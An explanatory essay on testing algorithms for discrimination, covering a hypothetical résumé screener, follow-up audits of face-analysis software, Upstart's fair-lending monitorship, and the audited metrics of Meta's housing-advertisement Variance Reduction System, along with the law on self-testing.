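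However, bias is often much easier to measure than the reliability of aircraft software. The FAA relies on evidence about process partly because measuring that reliability directly would take 300,000 years of flying. An auditor with a few hundred applicants' records for the résumé tool can calculate its selection rates in an afternoon, so there is little reason for a hiring-tool standard to cover only the process.

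## What happens after a test finds bias

Suppose the test shows that the résumé tool has an impact ratio of 0.7. The software company can try to fix the tool, restrict it to jobs where it passes, or withdraw it, as Amazon did with its screener. The hospital group can keep using it and defend it with a validation study showing that high scorers make better clerks. Both can also ignore the result, which New York City's law allows once the employer has published it.

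A company can most easily withdraw a biased product when the product matters little to its business. Verma and colleagues mention Twitter, which used software to crop photographs for previews. In 2021 the company confirmed that the software favoured white faces over black ones, then dropped it and showed whole photographs. A vendor whose only product is a résumé tool will try much harder to repair or justify it.

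### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of three commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that classified people as male or female from photographs. This is a different task from the face recognition that NIST tests. The audit used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three programs made almost no errors on light-skinned men and many on dark-skinned women.

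Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding the companies Amazon and Kairos, and published the results in 2019.

| Company | In the first audit? | Error rate for dark-skinned women, first audit | Same group, August 2018 | Light-skinned men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
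| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

Publicity is a plausible cause of the improvement. The three companies named in the first audit all released new versions within seven months of it, and their error rates fell most for the group the audit had highlighted. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, so their programs may have been improving too. The sample is also only five companies, and Microsoft or IBM may have been working on a new version anyway. Since the companies knew what kind of photographs the auditors had used, they could also have tuned their programs to similar ones.

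Outside audits may lead companies to fix only the faults that auditors publicise. The 2020 audit *Saving Face* found that Amazon's and Microsoft's systems had their smallest accuracy gaps between groups when guessing sex, the task on which auditors had already publicly tested them.

These error rates are now out of date. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in June 2020, and Amazon suspended police use of its software the same week, at first for a year and then indefinitely. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would remove guesses about sex, age and emotion from its face-analysis service. The audits probably contributed to these decisions, but the 2020 announcements came during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, which put far more pressure on the companies than the audits did.

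### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Two models with similar error rates can make mistakes about different people, so a developer can sometimes reduce adverse impact with little loss of accuracy. US disparate-impact law gives companies a reason to look for less discriminatory models, because a practice that serves a legitimate business need can still be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would also serve it.

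The company behind the résumé tool could search as follows, using its 1,000 test résumés and assuming, as before, that somebody knows who would have stayed a year:

1. It decides how much accuracy it can give up, for example one percentage point of precision.
2. It trains many versions of the tool, leaving out different inputs and changing the training settings. One version might ignore gaps in employment.
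3. It tests each version on résumés that it didn't use for training, and rejects any that lose too much precision.
4. From the remaining versions, it picks the one with the highest impact ratio.
5. It checks that version for new gaps by race, age and other characteristics, then tests it again on fresh data, because the best of many versions has usually been lucky.

Suppose three of the versions each recommend 264 people.

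| Version | Men recommended | Women recommended | Impact ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the current tool) | 180 of 600 | 84 of 400 | 0.70 | 198 of 264 (75.0%) |
| B | 168 of 600 | 96 of 400 | 0.86 | 196 of 264 (74.2%) |
| C | 158 of 600 | 106 of 400 | 0.99 | 185 of 264 (70.1%) |

Version C loses more precision than the company allows, so the company should choose B. Under B, twelve more women get a recommendation, and the employer loses two good clerks out of 198. If the company accepted no loss, it would have to keep A.

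### Upstart and its monitor

That was the main issue in the best-documented search of this kind. Upstart runs a lending platform that uses machine learning and information such as where applicants studied to decide who gets a loan and at what price. In February 2020 a campaign group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that people who had attended colleges serving mostly minority students paid more for loans than similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, monitor its model.

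In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor, Relman Colfax, found that no single input appeared to act as a close proxy for race or sex, though its tests could not rule out combinations of inputs that did. Black applicants were less likely to be approved than white applicants, and the gap was large enough to trigger a search for alternatives. The monitor had not adjusted this comparison for creditworthiness, so, as it had said in an earlier report, the gap did not by itself show a violation.

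The monitor then found a model that would probably have narrowed the gap and still met Upstart's needs. Upstart had updated its own model before the monitor finished the analysis, so the monitor could only recommend a method for future versions. Upstart adopted nearly all of it. For instance, it agreed to look for alternatives whenever a group's impact ratio was below 0.9, which is stricter than the four-fifths rule. But it rejected the monitor's test of how much accuracy an alternative could lose.

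As a simplified example, suppose a lender tests two models on 100,000 past loans. The current model predicts 80.0% of them correctly and the alternative 79.8%. With that many loans, the 95% confidence interval for the current model runs from about 79.75% to 80.25%. The monitor would accept the alternative because 79.8% lies within that range.

Upstart compares the two models directly. If they disagree on 2,000 loans, with the current model right on 1,100 and the alternative right on 900, the accuracy gap is 0.2 points, with an interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. The interval excludes zero, so the alternative is less accurate, and Upstart could reject it.

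Upstart's comparison is the better way to tell which model is more accurate, because both models face the same borrowers and much of the chance variation cancels out. The monitor's method also depends on the amount of data. With only 264 recommendations, the interval around version A's precision would run from about 70% to 80%, and even version C would just qualify. But the monitor has the better argument about the law, which is that the legal test should be whether the loss of accuracy matters to the business. Its proposed alternative performed almost the same as Upstart's model at predicting defaults, though Upstart also needed to predict early repayment. The monitor adds that some lenders keep using a model until its performance has dropped by 5%. Such a lender would struggle to justify rejecting a smaller drop that would help black applicants.

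Upstart replied that its business depends on outside lenders and investors who are very sensitive to accuracy. It also developed its own search method, which it says can reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this claim. The monitor warned that if an alternative must match the current model exactly, lenders will rarely adopt one, and elaborate testing could become "window-dressing". A sensible compromise would be for the lender to state, before the search, how much money it would accept losing for any other business reason.

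### The objection that the search itself discriminates

Some lawyers object that a company which chooses a model for its effect on racial groups is making a decision based on race. The main precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than black ones. The Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for disparate impact if it had used the results. On this view, a lender that discards its most accurate model because it approves too few black applicants is doing much the same thing.

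The comparison is imperfect because the firefighters had studied for the exam and passed it, whereas nobody has earned anything from a model that isn't yet in use. The Court also accepted that an employer designing a test may consider how to make it fair to everyone. Under version B, every applicant also faces the same rule, whatever their sex.

The strength of the objection also depends on how the developer conducts the search. It is weak if the developer trains several models without using race and compares their results afterwards. It is stronger against "adversarial debiasing", the technique behind Upstart's method, in which a second program checks for disparities during training and adjusts the model to reduce them. It is strongest against setting a different cut-off for each race. A company also has less reason to take any legal risk now that federal agencies have stopped enforcing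 disparate-impact rules.

### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta agreed to meet numerical targets for its algorithm's results and have an outside reviewer check them, which almost no other company has had to do. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued the company, alleging that Facebook's system for delivering housing advertisements discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled, paid the maximum penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System".

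The system compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has recently used Meta's services, weighted by how many advertisements they see. The actual audience is the people to whom Meta shows the advertisement. If $e_g$ is group $g$'s share of the first and $d_g$ its share of the second,

$$\text{variance}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g-d_g| .$$

Suppose women are 50% of the eligible audience but receive 62% of the impressions (showings of an advertisement to one person). The variance is 12%, because Meta would have to move 12% of the impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience. Meta sells each impression by auction, so the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to shift delivery towards the group that has received too few impressions. Meta uses the sex that people state in their profiles and estimates race with BISG, the method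 based on surname and address.

The targets set the share of housing advertisements that had to stay within a variance of 10% or 5%, and they rose in stages during 2023. The reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, published the first results in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and later ones in a 2024 report of the same title. These figures are for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions.

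| Maximum variance | Target for April 2023 | Result, January to April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, but the check was limited. Meta proposed the reviewer, Guidehouse, with the department's consent, and paid it. Guidehouse received only totals for each advertisement, not individual records, and recalculated the variance from those totals. Its figures matched Meta's exactly, which rules out arithmetic errors but not errors in the totals.

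To check Meta's method, Guidehouse also ran it on invented users. Meta assigns people to a racial group if BISG gives them at least a 50% chance of belonging to it. When Guidehouse raised this threshold to 60%, which is also within normal practice, it calculated that the share of invented advertisements within the 10% limit fell from 96.0% to 59.5%. The fall might be much smaller for real advertisements, but a technical choice that few people would notice could decide whether a company meets its target.

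Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system independently in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They bought pairs of identical advertisements for products such as insurance and golf, and labelled one of each pair as a housing advertisement to switch the system on. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. However, the researchers could not see the eligible audience, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences that the system produced, which may make the system look somewhat better than it is.

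The researchers also found that when Meta's system was on, an advertisement reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12.0% more for each person reached. The targets allow a company to equalise access by showing an advertisement to fewer people in the favoured group without showing it to more people in the other. The researchers tried an alternative that split each advertiser's budget, and it reached more people in every group than Meta's system did.

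The targets have other loopholes. They count impressions, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. They also give every advertisement the same weight, although in a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% received 79% of the impressions. If housing advertisements follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. Imana and colleagues do not claim that Meta has done this, but they recommend separate targets for large and small advertisements.

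Meta said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend the system to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement did not cover. The system seems to work less well for those advertisements. When Imana and colleagues labelled an advertisement for a hair product as housing, about 43% of its impressions went to black users. The figure was 55% to 60% when they labelled it as a job or credit advertisement, and 60% to 65% without a label. They tested only one advertisement, repeated three times under each label, but the results suggest that Meta does more when a court can enforce a numerical target.

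The Justice Department had announced that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026, and Meta's duty to meet the targets and pay someone to check its results ended with it. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta. The Justice Department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists no reviewer's report after October 2024, and later results do not appear to be public. Anyone with an advertiser's account can still repeat the paired test, which may now be the best way to find out whether the system works as well as before.

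### When to test again

Any change to the model can undo a fix, so Upstart now tests for adverse impact before every update. How much testing a change requires should depend on what has changed. The résumé company can rerun its standard tests automatically if it retrains its tool on newer records of the same kind. But if it adds video interviews or starts predicting supervisors' ratings, it needs a new audit, because the old audit criteria may no longer apply. The change plans that the FDA approves for medical software make a similar distinction.

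A regulator that insists on reviewing changes to a model can lose the company's cooperation. In 2020 the CFPB gave Upstart a no-action letter, a statement that the agency did not intend to take certain enforcement action against it. In return, Upstart had to tell the agency about significant model changes in advance and regularly test for adverse impact. In 2022 Upstart wanted to add many new inputs without waiting for the agency's review, so it had the letter ended early.

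The results can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose version B recommends 28% of men, 26% of women without a career break and 12% of women with one. If a fifth of the women have had a break, the women's overall rate is 23.2% and the impact ratio is 0.83. The hospital group then advertises on a website for parents returning to work, and half of its female applicants have had a break. The women's overall rate falls to 19% and the ratio to 0.68.

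A change in the applicant pool can also hide a problem. Relman Colfax points out that equal approval rates are not reassuring if a lender's marketing has already screened out disadvantaged applicants. Employers should therefore retest when they change where they advertise, what cut-off they use or which jobs they fill, and when the vendor updates the tool, because a yearly audit would miss most of these changes.

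### Whether fear of lawsuits discourages testing

Test results can become evidence in court, and Cathy O'Neil's account of lawyers who turn down audits suggests that this deters some companies from testing. Other companies have their lawyers commission the tests to claim legal privilege, which keeps the results from applicants and often from regulators. The evidence is mostly anecdotal because nobody can count the tests companies decided not to run.

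Avoiding tests is also risky. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle claims by Massachusetts's attorney general, including one that it had failed to test its lending model for disparate impact.

Several laws protect companies that test for bias and act on the results. US credit law lets a lender keep a "self-test" confidential if it corrects any likely violation it finds. This protection covers only tests that produce new information, such as paired tests with invented applicants. It does not cover impact ratios calculated from existing loan files, although these are the more useful test for disparate impact. Massachusetts gives employers a defence against pay-discrimination claims if they have reviewed their pay in good faith within the past three years and made reasonable progress in closing unjustified gaps. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers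 a defence to some companies that discover a violation through their own testing.

Critics object that a company could run an easy test to gain legal protection, leaving its applicants without compensation. For example, pooling different jobs might produce a ratio of 0.9 and give the company a legal defence. If the results are secret, applicants also can't tell whether the test was any good.

These objections are strong against full immunity but weaker against a narrower rule. Under that rule, a company that used a test specified by the regulator, reported the results and fixed the problem by a deadline would avoid extra penalties, but could still have to compensate applicants. The company would still be worse off than if its tool had never discriminated. Fear of compensation claims might therefore continue to discourage some tests, so the regulator would also need to penalise companies that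 don't test at all.
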